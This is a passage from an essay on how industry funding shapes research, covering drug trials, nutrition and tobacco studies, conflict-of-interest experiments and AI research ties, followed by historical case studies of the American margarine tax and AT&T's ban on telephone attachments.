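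Checking a study's methods may not catch the bias, because a company can run a technically excellent trial and still get the answer it wanted. As the last row of the table shows, sponsored studies were better than the others at blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who is getting which treatment. Cochrane found no difference on the other standard checks, such as how researchers assigned patients to groups.

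The findings on nutrition research are closer to those on tobacco research. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, classified the conclusions of 500 papers on meat and health without knowing who had ties to the industry. The conclusions favoured meat in three quarters of the papers funded by the meat industry and in all 16 papers with an author from the industry, compared with 10 percent of the independently funded papers.

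### Perhaps companies back better products

These gaps may exist because sponsored trials test better drugs. A large late-stage trial costs a drug company about $21 million, by one estimate cited in the SPIRIT guideline, so a sensible company abandons weak drugs before that stage. A public funder may prefer to test old or doubtful treatments that no company would pay to study. In that case, a reader would be wrong to trust sponsored trials less because of their funding. Cochrane's ratios can't rule this out, because the sponsored and independent studies were often about different products.

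Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials that tested the same combination of psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. A drug looked substantially more effective when its own manufacturer had sponsored the trial. Companies picking better drugs to test cannot explain this difference, because the drugs were the same.

Oostrom's initial analysis covered 509 published trials. In one comparison, ScienceBlog reports, the antidepressant Effexor beat Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that its maker, Wyeth, paid for alone, and in one of the three trials with other funding. This comparison proves little by itself, since a gap at least this large in Wyeth's favour would arise by chance about one time in eight. The argument that funding changes findings depends on the pattern across many drugs. Observable differences between the trials did not explain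 that pattern, but selective publication explained an important part of it. Oostrom concludes that registering trials in advance may be an effective remedy.

So the reply doesn't fully explain the gap for psychiatric drugs, though it may still account for some of the gap elsewhere. Teimouri and colleagues counted a finding of high nutritional value as favourable to meat, alongside findings about cancer and heart disease. An industry that pays for studies of protein and leaves studies of cancer to others will get favourable conclusions that are true. Those papers are sound evidence about protein but irrelevant to questions about cancer.

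### Routes that need no false data

Choosing which questions get studied is probably the most comfortable way for a company to influence research, because nobody has to do anything wrong. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) points out that Coca-Cola has paid for extensive research on how inactivity contributes to obesity. Cigarette companies set up the Center for Indoor Air Research, and 70 percent of the peer-reviewed projects it funded were about pollutants other than tobacco smoke. A company can also find scientists who already hold convenient views, fund them and leave them alone. Their careers prosper, and the field shifts without anyone changing their mind. The effect is greatest where one firm pays for most of the research on its own product, as Ethyl did with leaded gasoline.

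A sponsor can also favor its product through the choice of comparator, meaning whatever the product is tested against. A new drug will look more effective if the rival drug is given at too low a dose, and gentler if the rival is given at too high a dose, even if every number in the trial is accurate.

Researchers also choose which outcome to measure and when. Twitter, now X, studied whether user-written notes could slow the spread of misleading posts, and reported that people engaged less with a post once it carried a note. Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that most of the sharing had already happened before the note appeared. Counting all shares, before and after the note, would have shown a much smaller effect.

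Their example from statistics is more debatable. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as striking as the one observed if there were really no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Meta, the owner of Facebook, accepted anything below 0.1 in a study of benefits to users' well-being. In work on the 2020 American election, a 2.6 percent drop in votes for Donald Trump among people who stopped using the platform had a p-value of 0.015, which rose to 0.076 after a correction for the number of outcomes tested. The researchers reported no significant effect, although 0.076 would have met the standard used for well-being. The inconsistency shows that a choice few readers notice can decide whether an effect is reported as significant. It doesn't show that anyone picked the stricter test to hide a harm, because correcting for many outcomes is good practice and the election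 studies were collaborations.

Then the company decides what to publish. Philip Morris bought a laboratory in Germany whose scientists found that the smoke drifting off a cigarette's burning end was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. According to Bero, executives in the United States decided which of the laboratory's findings to release, and they did not publish this one. Readers of the published work therefore saw a biased selection of the results.

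Finally, a study's conclusion can turn a modest result into a confident recommendation. This appears to happen more often in sponsored work, based on Cochrane's figure of 0.83. It is also the easiest distortion for an outsider to detect, because the results are printed a few pages earlier.

### Bias that feels like judgement

Tobacco executives knew what they were hiding, but experiments suggest that a stake in the outcome can also change what honest people see in the evidence. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of students the file of a Texas lawsuit in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and both lost money if they took longer to settle. Before bargaining, each privately wrote down what a neutral person would consider a fair settlement and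 guessed what a real judge who had read the file had awarded. Students earned a bonus for guessing close to the judge's figure, so wishful thinking could cost them money.

Some pairs learned which side they were on before they read the file, and others only afterwards. The motorcyclists' guesses of what the judge would award were on average about $18,500 higher than the drivers' when pairs learned their roles first, and about $7,000 higher when they learned them after reading. Views of a fair settlement diverged in a similar way. Of the pairs who knew their roles from the start, 28 percent failed to settle, compared with 6 percent of the others.

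Everyone had the same file and nobody could hide any of it, so much of the bias must have arisen as they read it. In a follow-up, *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff asked people to list the weaknesses in their own side's case before negotiating. Failures to settle fell from 35 percent to 4 percent. Explaining the bias to participants had no such effect.

The students had held their stake for less than an hour. An engineer who has spent years on a model and owns a large share of the company has much more reason to interpret a test result favorably. But the engineer will eventually learn something from how the model behaves in use, while the students got no feedback before they had to commit themselves. The experiment shows that sincerity is a poor guide to accuracy, but it doesn't measure how large the error would be inside an AI company.

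### When disclosure backfires

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to disclose it. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, using jars of coins. Volunteers saw each jar briefly from a distance and estimated its value. Advisers, who could examine the jar closely, sent them a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the volunteer's estimate was accurate, and others earned more when it was high.

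| What the adviser earned money for | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate estimates | about $16 | about $14 |
| High estimates, with the volunteer unaware | about $20 | about $17 |
| High estimates, with the volunteer informed | about $24 | about $18 |

Volunteers who knew about the conflict discounted the advice by about $6 instead of $3. But the advisers had raised their figures by $4, which more than offset the extra discount. Disclosure left the volunteers with less money and the advisers with more. Some advisers may have exaggerated to make up for the discount they expected. Others may have felt it was acceptable to mislead someone who had been warned.

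Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure works better. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. Many turned it down knowing that they would have to disclose it, and their advice improved. Sah's *Conflict of Interest Disclosure as a Reminder of Professional Norms* (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where the setting reminded advisers that the client came first, as medicine tends to.

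A university researcher offered a grant by an AI company is in roughly the same position as Sah and Loewenstein's advisers, because she can refuse it. The company's own safety staff can't avoid the conflict of interest without resigning, so disclosing it in their reports will have less effect. Changing who chooses and pays the assessor may be more effective, as an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests.

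### What researchers have measured in AI

The comparison between technology and tobacco became prominent with Abdalla and Abdalla's *The Grey Hoodie Project*, first released in 2020, before ChatGPT. At four leading universities, they found that most of the AI researchers whose funding they could trace had taken money from large technology companies. They didn't test whether these ties changed anyone's findings. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) reprints their comparison of the two industries and adds a newer case, in which five of the seventeen people who wrote an article on how evidence should guide AI policy had commercial affiliations that the article didn't disclose. One of the five was Meta's vice president of AI research.

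Most recent studies also count ties to industry. Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that produced today's chatbots. Nearly 28 percent of the papers, and more than a third of those from 2024, had at least one author from industry. They treat any such affiliation as a conflict, whether or not it affected the work. The field's main professional association did not require authors to submit a conflict-of-interest statement, though many journals require one.

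Industry-funded work is also cited more. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) reports that 12 percent of industry-funded papers at leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2022 became highly cited, compared with 4 percent of papers with other funding and 2 percent of papers with none. Better computers and researchers could explain this difference as easily as undue influence could.

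*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence about the choice of questions by comparing five AI companies with six American universities. The companies concentrated on testing and adjusting models before release, and only 4 percent of their generative AI papers dealt with risks in use, such as medical errors, persuasion or misinformation. The universities' share was only 6 percent, so commercial interest can't be the whole explanation. The gap was wider on misinformation, where the universities published 53 papers and the companies 8, although the universities published little more than twice as many papers overall.

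Payment in kind may affect methods too. In *Open Science, Closed Models*, Trišović and Sivaloganathan (2026) linked the funding of 104,226 scientific papers to the AI models their authors used. Papers whose authors received cloud computing credits from companies were less likely to rely on open-weight models. The credits may not be the cause, since scientists who already wanted a closed model may have been the ones who applied for them. The choice of model matters because outsiders can't download a closed model and rerun the analysis on the same version years later.

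Social media research is further along and may be the closest precedent, since the companies there also control the data. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature* and related journals for industry ties. About half had ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X recent enough to require disclosure, but only 20 percent disclosed any tie in print. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on why users share false headlines and scarce in research on how the platforms work. This pattern is consistent with companies preferring research on users' behaviour to research on product design, though the study could not establish that funding caused it.

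None of this measures, as Barnes and Bero did, whether people with ties reach more comforting conclusions from the same evidence. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products*, which pooled studies of AI software that looks for broken bones in scans, includes a small comparison that comes closer. The software caught 94 percent of fractures in the four industry-funded studies and 89 percent in the eleven others. It correctly cleared 86 percent of the unbroken bones in the funded studies and 90 percent in the others. The margins of error overlap, and software set to flag fractures more readily would produce the same pattern, so the comparison shows no clear funding effect in either direction.

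### From medicine to AI

Adjusting an AI company's safety claims by the figures of 1.34 or 88 from studies of medicine and tobacco would be false precision. The size of the effect varies enormously even between those two industries, probably because a review article leaves more to the author's judgement than a drug trial does, and because the evidence on passive smoking threatened the cigarette companies' core business.

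The ways that money changes findings carry over to AI much better, since an AI company also chooses its questions, its comparisons and what to publish. In some respects it has more freedom than a drug company. Drug trials have public registries and widely accepted measures of success, while an AI developer can often design a new test for each model and drop it if the results are awkward. This suggests that the distortion in AI could be larger than what Cochrane found. But repeating a drug trial takes years and a lot of money, while an outsider with access to a model can repeat many tests in days. Where developers grant that access, outsiders should catch misleading results sooner.

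The direction of the bias is also less predictable in AI research. Cigarette companies always wanted findings that smoke was harmless. An AI company wants customers to think its model is safe, but it may also want investors to think it is dangerously powerful. Safety nonprofits gain from alarming findings, and we can learn very little from the available studies about how strongly that affects their research. Trišović and Sivaloganathan, for instance, put Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, in the same "private" category as Google.

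A version of Oostrom's comparison could settle some of this. Developers, safety groups and people with no stake would each test the same models for the same hazard, register their methods beforehand and publish every result. If the developers' figures were consistently lower than the others', or the safety groups' consistently higher, the difference would measure the funding effect in AI.

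## Margarine and the dairy industry, 1886 to 1950

In the 1880s American dairy farmers warned the public that margarine, a cheap substitute for butter, was dangerous to eat. They stood to lose a lot of money if people bought it. They were wrong about nearly every danger they named, but right that shops were passing margarine off as butter. A century later, researchers found that many of the margarines on sale by that time raised the risk of heart disease.

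The French inventor Hippolyte Mège-Mouriès developed margarine around 1869, when Napoleon III wanted a cheaper fat for the poor and the armed forces. He warmed minced beef suet with chopped sheep's stomachs, whose digestive juices freed the fat from the tissue. Then he pressed out the softer fat and churned it with milk, water and yellow dye. Margarine reached the American market in 1873, according to Zócalo Public Square's *When the Government Decided the Spread on Your Toast Should Be Pink*. Within about a decade, 37 American companies were making it, according to National Geographic.

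Dairy farmers blamed margarine for their falling income. T. L. McAlpine's *Oleomargarine and Butterine* (1886), a pamphlet drawn from a newspaper campaign against margarine, gives the average New York price of butter from the eastern states as 29½ cents a pound in 1882 and 22 cents in 1885. But dealers in the city sold 17 percent more butter in 1885 than in 1882. Farmers were probably producing more butter, which would have lowered the price even without margarine.

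### Acid, tapeworms and digestion

The campaigners had a legal reason to talk about health. Courts had struck down some of the early state laws against margarine. New York's dairy commissioner, J. K. Brown, explained that a state could probably only regulate how shops sold margarine if it was wholesome, but could ban it outright if it was unwholesome. Anyone who wanted a ban therefore had to claim that margarine was harmful, and would have looked for a way to do so however safe it was. The warnings alone should have done little to persuade a listener, so the evidence that came with them matters.

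Charles Moses, who packed margarine by hand in a New York factory, told a state senate committee that it had eaten away one of his fingernails and made holes in his boots. Other witnesses blamed nitric acid, which some makers admitted using to remove the smell of lard. The testimony did not establish how much acid remained in the margarine people ate. McAlpine also asserts that every process used nitric acid, but the pamphlet's summaries of seventeen patents mention it only once, in a process that then washes the lard with water.

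Robert Littler, secretary of a national butter, cheese and egg association, asked why there had been so many tapeworms and cases of Bright's disease, a kidney disorder, since margarine came into use. He gave no figures showing that either had increased, or that people who ate margarine suffered from them more than people who ate butter.

Brown commissioned experiments in which chemists put margarine and butter into a fluid that imitated stomach juices. In some trials the margarine kept its shape for at least two hours after the butter had dissolved, and Brown concluded that margarine was unfit to eat. The difference was real, but a food that dissolves slowly in a dish isn't necessarily harmful. The chemists had also made these samples from patent formulas, so the results may not have applied to margarine sold in shops.

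The strongest health claim against margarine concerned its fat. A chemist for the Brooklyn health board had seen farmers render the fat of hogs that had died of cholera and send the lard to market. Another chemist could not tell this lard from the lard of healthy hogs, and margarine makers did not heat their fat enough to reliably kill bacteria. Hog cholera doesn't infect people, but other animal diseases do, and customers could not have detected them. This was a good argument for inspecting the fat, whether it was used in margarine or sold as lard.

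Butter also carried risks. Dairies rarely pasteurised their milk, which could pass tuberculosis from cows to people. A labour leader from Ohio made this point to Congress in 1901, though he exaggerated when he said that margarine was completely free of germs.

By then the health argument had lost most of its force. In the U.S. Senate Committee on Agriculture and Forestry's *The Oleomargarine Bill* (1901), members who opposed a higher tax cited twelve scientists who considered margarine wholesome. One of them, Henry Alvord, headed the dairy division at the Department of Agriculture. He said that most margarine was as wholesome as low-grade butter, and cleaner. His job was to promote dairying, so he had little to gain from saying so. Most of the twelve opinions were presented without the tests behind them, and the margarine makers may have collected some of the opinions. But even the committee's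 majority, which wanted the higher tax, argued that shops and hotels were deceiving people, not that margarine was harmful.

### Two cents a pound

That deception was common and profitable. Joseph Sampson, an Iowa dairyman, visited a margarine factory and asked the owner how he branded his tubs. "Anything a man pleases," the owner replied. Sampson estimated that the best grade cost 15 cents a pound to make, and that the maker sold it for 20 cents and the grocer for 25. Grocers could charge that much because customers thought they were buying butter.

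Dairy farmers asked Congress for a tax of 10 cents a pound on margarine. One petition in the Congressional Record for 1886 sought the tax both to save the dairy industry from ruin and to protect consumers from fraud. Honest grocers also backed the campaign, so its supporters included people with moral reasons as well as people who stood to profit. The Congressional Record also includes a protest from a trades assembly in western Pennsylvania that the only reason anyone had given for the bill was that margarine competed with butter.

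The U.S. Congress settled on a smaller tax. *An act defining butter* (1886), usually known as the Oleomargarine Act, charged manufacturers two cents a pound and importers 15 cents. It also required annual licences, which cost $600 for a manufacturer, $480 for a wholesaler and $48 for a retailer.

By Sampson's figures, a manufacturer earned five cents a pound before the tax, so it could cover the $600 licence fee by selling 12,000 pounds. The factory he visited could make 55,000 pounds in a day. A grocer, also earning five cents a pound, had to sell 960 pounds to recover the $48 fee, which might take a small shop much of the year. The licences therefore did little to stop large manufacturers, but they gave small shops a good reason not to stock margarine.

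The Act dealt with health separately from the tax. The head of the tax service could rule that a butter substitute contained harmful ingredients, and the government could then seize it. A maker who disagreed could appeal to a board made up of the surgeons general of the army and navy and the commissioner of agriculture. Concern for health could justify these seizures, but the tax fell on margarine that officials had not found harmful, so it is hard to see how health justified it.

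President Grover Cleveland signed the Act and defended it as a measure against fraud. He reasoned that the tax would not destroy the trade if people still wanted margarine once they knew what it was, and that a trade that depended on deceiving them was not a legitimate industry. This is a fair defence of a small tax that pays for inspection. It weakens as the tax rises, because a large enough tax will also drive away customers who know what they are buying.

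### Yellow margarine and sealed packages

States also passed their own laws. New York required labels on margarine in 1877, and Lafayette College's *Oleomargarine Legislation* describes later state laws that restricted its colour, taxed it or banned it. By the mid-1880s, 17 states regulated margarine's packaging and labels and seven prohibited it, according to Georgia Public Policy Foundation's *The Bitter Battle Over Bogus Butter*. By 1900, 32 states, home to four fifths of the US population, had banned margarine dyed to look like butter.

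Butter makers dyed their product too, because butter turns pale at some times of year and customers expected it to be yellow. But there was a serious argument for treating margarine differently, since grocers could read the label on a tub and hotel guests served from it could not. The Senate committee found that the 1886 Act had worked well for wholesalers but was of little value to consumers. It also found that some large manufacturers had promised to protect grocers whom states prosecuted, which is a reason to doubt that those manufacturers would have cooperated with a milder rule.

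Supporters of a higher tax said that shops sold four fifths of all yellow margarine illegally. That figure covered open sales as well as fraudulent ones, because most states had banned yellow margarine altogether. A grocer in those states broke the law even if the customer had asked for margarine by name.

The 1886 Act had made fraud easier. It required manufacturers to pack margarine in containers of at least ten pounds, so grocers had to open the tub and wrap smaller amounts for customers. Some left the required label off the wrapper. Opponents of the higher tax proposed that manufacturers sell margarine only in sealed packages of one or two pounds, with the word "oleomargarine" pressed into the margarine and printed on the wrapper. A tax stamp would go around the outside, and grocers could not open the package. The opponents said that the treasury secretary and a former head of the tax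 service thought this would prevent most of the fraud.

Sealed packages would have stopped most of the cheating in shops without making margarine more expensive for people who wanted it, but they would not have helped the hotel guest. Voteview's *57th Congress > House > Vote 15* records that on 12 February 1902 the House rejected, by 163 votes to 116, James Wadsworth's motion to replace the tax bill with a substitute. The substitute amended the same two sections of the 1886 Act as the sealed-package plan, which Wadsworth had supported two years earlier.

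Congress instead raised the tax on yellow margarine to ten cents a pound and cut the tax on undyed margarine to a quarter of a cent. The new law also made margarine subject to the laws of any state it entered, and it provided for the inspection and marking of renovated butter, which dealers made by melting and reworking stale butter (*Oleomargarine, Adulterated Butter, Etc*).

Some supporters were open about their aim. Wisconsin's food commissioner told the House committee that it was to "drive the oleomargarine manufacturers out of the business". William Hoard, president of the National Dairy Union, called the ten-cent tax "repressive taxation". Steelworkers were then paying about 15 cents a pound for yellow margarine, so an extra eight cents would have raised the price by about half. They could buy white margarine instead, but their representative said many disliked it because it looked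 like lard.

The Supreme Court upheld the tax in 1904 and declined to examine the motives behind it. Manufacturers eventually sold white margarine with a capsule of dye for customers to mix in at home. A 1948 advertisement that Zócalo Public Square reproduces calls the capsule a "color berry".

President Harry Truman signed the repeal of the federal margarine tax on 16 March 1950, according to American Heritage's *Time Machine*. Congress replaced the tax with rules much closer to the plan it had turned down. Shops had to sell yellow margarine in labelled packages of one pound or less. Restaurants had to tell customers that they served it, and either label each portion or cut it into a triangle. Congress could have written these rules, which also covered hotel guests, in 1902.

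### Whose interests the laws followed

Economic historians have asked whether food laws of this period mainly served consumers or producers. In *The Origins of State Pure Food Regulation*, Law (2003) examined whether states passed their laws because producers of traditional foods wanted to keep out substitutes or because buyers needed help judging what they were buying. Law found that the evidence fits the second explanation better.

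Margarine may have been an exception. Dupré (1999) writes in *If It's Yellow, It Must Be Butter* that no other food has been treated so harshly around the world, and looks to the influence of interest groups to explain why. Canada was even stricter than the United States, and Quebec still banned yellow margarine when Dupré was writing. The two findings are compatible. Buyers couldn't tell margarine from butter, which explains why legislators wanted labels but not why they taxed a labelled product so heavily.

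Law and Libecap, in *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, found that producers, reformers and the press all helped bring about the federal food and drug law of 1906. The groups behind the law gained less than they had expected because they could not control the agency that enforced it. The margarine tax was a less risky way for the dairy industry to benefit, since an official collecting ten cents a pound has little discretion.

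Later events also suggest that votes on margarine followed farm income. In 1901 cattle and hog farmers joined the makers of cottonseed oil in opposing the higher tax, because margarine contained their products. When manufacturers turned to other crops, including soybeans, Midwestern members of Congress represented soybean growers as well as dairy farmers. Historians at the U.S. House of Representatives say these members' opposition to margarine then weakened. If they had opposed margarine because they thought it was unhealthy, it shouldn't have mattered who grew the ingredients.

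### Trans fats

In the early twentieth century, chemists learned to harden liquid vegetable oils by adding hydrogen. The molecules in these oils have bends that stop them from packing together into a solid. An incomplete reaction with hydrogen removes some of the bends and straightens others. Fats with the straightened molecules are called trans fats, and American margarine contained a lot of them for much of the century.

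In 1990 the Dutch researchers Ronald Mensink and Martijn Katan reported an experiment in which 59 volunteers ate three diets for three weeks each. Compared with the unsaturated fat found in olive oil, trans fat raised the type of cholesterol that clogs arteries and lowered the type that protects them. Three years later, a study of about 85,000 American nurses found that the fifth who ate the most trans fat had about a 50 percent higher risk of coronary heart disease than the fifth who ate the least. Other habits could account for part of that gap, but the cholesterol experiment had already shown how trans fat could cause it. In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration decided that partly hydrogenated oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe" and gave food companies three years to remove them.

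A family that refused margarine in 1960 because of the old dairy warnings probably avoided a real hazard, the trans fat in partly hydrogenated oil, but only by luck. The campaigners of 1886 had warned of acid, tapeworms and slow digestion. They had no evidence about heart disease, and partly hydrogenated oil did not yet exist. Beef fat and butter both naturally contain a little trans fat, so the margarine of 1886 probably had no more of it than the butter it replaced.

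The 1902 tax would have been the wrong remedy even if the campaigners had known that trans fat was harmful. The rate depended on colour, so white margarine with just as much trans fat was taxed at a quarter of a cent per pound. The margarine tax did not cover the partly hydrogenated shortening that bakers used in biscuits and pies.

New processed foods can do harm that takes decades to detect, as trans fats did, and a defender of the dairy farmers could argue that people were therefore right to be cautious. But that argument applies equally to every new food, so it doesn't justify singling out the one that competed with butter. It does support tracking the health of people who eat new foods, as the nurses' study eventually did, but the dairy industry didn't campaign for that.

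## Telephone attachments and AT&T's claim of harm to the network

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century, had a better safety argument than the dairy farmers. It banned customers from attaching anything it had not supplied to its telephones or lines, and warned that other companies' equipment could electrocute repair staff and ruin other people's calls. Engineers later confirmed that badly made equipment could cause both problems, but the ban also covered devices that posed neither risk.

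The ban was part of AT&T's tariff, the list of charges and conditions that a telephone company files with its regulator. It applied to any "equipment, apparatus, circuit or device not furnished by the telephone company", and a customer who ignored it could lose telephone service. Similar wording had been in place since 1911, according to the online History of Computer Communications, and AT&T thought the ban extended even to a plastic cover on the telephone book in a public booth.

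AT&T also owned Western Electric, which manufactured telephone equipment, so the ban protected Western Electric's sales. Because AT&T objected to almost any attachment, even a cover for a telephone book, its objection to a particular device was very weak evidence that the device was dangerous.

### A cup over the mouthpiece

The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped on to a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold it since 1921, and more than 125,000 had been put into use. Telephone companies told sellers and customers that using it violated the tariff, and some distributors stopped selling it. In December 1948 the maker complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the agency that regulates interstate telephone service. The FCC heard final arguments in November 1951 and ruled for AT&T four years later.

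AT&T had claimed only one physical harm, that people would leave the telephone off the hook because the cup was clumsy. The FCC dismissed this as "largely conjectural" but still banned the cup, because a speaker who pressed it to the face for privacy sounded quieter and somewhat distorted at the other end. The loss could reach 13 decibels, a twentyfold drop in power.

In *Hush-A-Phone Corporation v. United States of America* (1956), a federal appeals court overturned the ruling. Judge David Bazelon pointed out that the cup affected only the two people on the call. The telephone companies accepted that customers could get the same privacy by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which might distort the voice even more. Bazelon concluded that customers have a right to use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental". After that, AT&T had to justify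 a ban by showing that a device harmed its staff, its equipment or other customers, and not just the quality of its owner's calls.

The FCC could have made this mistake honestly, without regulatory capture, if it relied on AT&T for its knowledge of the network. Bazelon was more troubled by the procedure. AT&T could sell its own equipment until the FCC told it to stop, but a competitor needed the FCC's permission before selling any. Under that arrangement, a weak safety argument can benefit the incumbent even if it eventually fails, because the incumbent keeps its market while the regulator decides.

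Tran (2019), in *The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States*, calls 1956 an important turning point in the history of telecommunications, but little changed for most inventors for another twelve years. The FCC ordered AT&T to allow any device that did not harm its staff, its facilities or the public. AT&T responded with a new tariff that still prohibited devices connecting the telephone network to another communications system, and the FCC let it take effect.

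### The Carterfone

Thomas Carter, a Texan inventor, sold a device called the Carterfone, which linked a telephone to a two-way radio. An operator at a radio base station placed a telephone handset in its cradle, and the device passed sound between the telephone and the radio. It switched on the radio transmitter whenever the person on the telephone spoke. No wire ran from it to the telephone line. Carter sold about 3,500 between 1959 and 1966, while telephone companies warned customers not to use them. He sued under antitrust law, and the court sent the technical question to the FCC.

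Bernard Strassburg, who ran the FCC bureau in charge of telephone companies, had a larger purpose in taking up the case. History of Computer Communications explains that the ban was also hindering people who wanted to connect computers over telephone lines. According to the economic historian Peter Temin, Strassburg insisted that AT&T explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage the network, not just how it might inconvenience the people who used it.

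After a hearing of only seven days, the examiner found that the Carterfone was harmless and that customers needed it. He would still have kept the general ban, because he feared "serious harm to the heart of the nation's communications network" from devices he had not examined.

In June 1968 the commissioners struck down the whole ban. Commissioner Nicholas Johnson wrote in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) that nobody had shown the examiner's fear to be substantial. AT&T had argued that it needed absolute control over every part of the system because it was responsible for the whole. It said that with several suppliers, no one would be responsible for making the parts work together, and that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. Johnson replied that AT&T could set reasonable technical standards and revise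 them as the network changed. The owner of an outdated device would then have to rebuild it or stop using it.

The examiner had partly excused AT&T because it had not known that the Carterfone was harmless. Johnson thought this was irrelevant, since AT&T had banned the device without regard to its effects. His approach is sensible when an incumbent is well placed to run a test but does not want to know the result.

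The commissioners knew much less about the hazard of attachments in general than their confident tone suggests. They had good evidence about one device, which had no electrical connection to the line. Their decision was sound mainly because it still let AT&T keep harmful equipment off the network.

### AT&T's protective box

AT&T used this freedom to write a new tariff, which the FCC's *"Foreign Attachment" Tariff Revisions* (1968) describes. From January 1969 customers could attach their own equipment if the signals it sent stayed within numerical limits. To wire it directly to the line, they had to use a connecting device that the telephone company supplied. Equipment that sent dialling and other control signals also had to come from the company. An ordinary telephone sends such signals, so customers still could not plug in telephones bought elsewhere.

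The box had a real engineering purpose. It could block dangerous voltages and limit loud signals no matter who had made the equipment behind it, so AT&T did not have to inspect anyone's products. But customers had to pay for it. John Higdon (1992), in the online discussion *Exactly What Was Carterfone?*, recalled that the box for a home answering machine cost $100 to install and $5.50 a month, or $430 over five years, on top of the price of the machine. This is one customer's memory, and charges may have differed elsewhere. Customers who rented AT&T's own equipment did not need the box, so AT&T raised its rivals' costs without raising its own.

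Many businesses objected that the tariff again treated harmless equipment as harmful. The Departments of Justice and Defense asked the FCC to investigate. The majority of commissioners answered that the Carterfone decision covered adding equipment to the telephone system, not replacing parts of it such as the telephone. They let the tariff take effect without approving it, and told their staff to discuss the remaining problems with the industry in informal meetings. Johnson dissented because telephone companies and large customers would be well represented at those meetings and ordinary households would not.

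AT&T's own exceptions weakened its case. Railroads, pipeline companies, power companies and the armed forces could already send control signals from their own equipment under certain conditions, so outsiders could clearly do so safely. Households, unlike railroads, don't employ engineers. That is a good reason to check household equipment before sale, but it doesn't follow that AT&T should supply it.

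### Checking the harms one at a time

The FCC asked the National Academy of Sciences to examine the engineering. Besides its chairman, the Academy's panel had fourteen members, including an assistant vice president of AT&T, a vice president of its research arm, Bell Laboratories, and an executive of another telephone company. Others came from firms such as Xerox and the computer maker Univac, which had reason to want easier connection. The panel's report, *A Technical Analysis of the Common Carrier/User Interconnections Area* (1970), concluded that uncontrolled connection would harm the network.

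*Transmission and Protection Considerations*, a chapter of the National Academy of Sciences' report, explains how attachments could cause harm. The most serious danger was to repair staff, who worked barehanded on cables of up to 2,700 pairs of wires because the wires were too fine to handle in rubber gloves. If a faulty machine put 110-volt mains power on its telephone line, the line's protective devices would usually not react, and the current could kill someone repairing a neighbour's line. The panel thought this was perhaps the easiest source of dangerous voltage to guard against, because the voltage could enter only where the customer's equipment met the line, and protection at that point would be enough.

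Excessive signal power was a subtler problem. Long-distance systems carried many calls through shared amplifiers. Background hiss drowned out signals that were too weak, and the amplifiers distorted signals that were too strong, making calls interfere with one another. Calls were clearest when each channel averaged 16 decibels below a milliwatt, or about a fortieth of a milliwatt. An active signal could be 3 decibels stronger because people on a call take turns to speak and some channels are idle. Another decibel allowed for the usual loss between the local exchange and the point where engineers defined the standard. The limit at the exchange was therefore 12 decibels below a milliwatt, or about a sixteenth of a milliwatt, averaged over any three seconds.

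A manufacturer could design equipment to meet that limit, but might not have wanted to. Exceeding it gains nothing for people talking on the telephone, but a stronger signal means fewer errors for someone sending computer data and more noise for other customers. The makers of data equipment therefore had a reason to exceed the limit, and a regulator would have been unwise to accept their assurances more readily than AT&T's warnings.

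Long-distance exchanges used a tone of about 2,600 hertz to control calls, and a customer's machine that happened to produce the same tone could also cut off a call or cause a billing error. The exchanges' receivers ignored the tone if the signal had at least as much power at lower frequencies, so AT&T required that a signal's power between 2,450 and 2,750 hertz never exceed its power between 800 and 2,450 hertz.

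The panel also warned about line balance. The two wires of a telephone pair have to be electrically matched, or conversations leak into neighbouring pairs. Grounding one wire of a pair increased the leakage by 20 decibels, or a hundredfold in power. Grounding one wire in each of two pairs could increase it by 60 decibels, or a millionfold. The customer responsible might not notice, because their own telephone could still sound normal.

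AT&T's hazard claim was true on all these points, and the panel found that the signal limits in its tariff had a proper technical basis. But the panel found that people with ordinary technical skills could understand and apply such limits. AT&T's boxes would protect the network, and so would a programme of standards with enforced certification of equipment, installation and maintenance. Certifying maintenance partly answered AT&T's worry about divided responsibility, because equipment that is sound when sold can fail years later. Neither method had to slow innovation much. The choice between them depended on economic and social questions that the panel left to others.

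The panel's two main conclusions were that the hazard was real and that certification would work. The second is more persuasive because it went against AT&T's interest, and two senior people from the Bell System helped reach it. AT&T's staff on the panel had reason to want the first conclusion, though the members from Xerox and Univac also accepted it.

The telephone companies also had the advantage of knowing how the network's amplifiers, cables and exchanges behaved. An outside engineer could check the arithmetic behind the power limit, but only with the companies' measurements. Most of the existing literature on the subject consisted of papers that organisations submitted to the panel. The panel blamed "considerable misunderstanding" on the poor exchange of information between telephone companies, customers and manufacturers. Before then, a manufacturer would have had trouble finding out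 what evidence it needed to show that its product was harmless.

### Registration and its results

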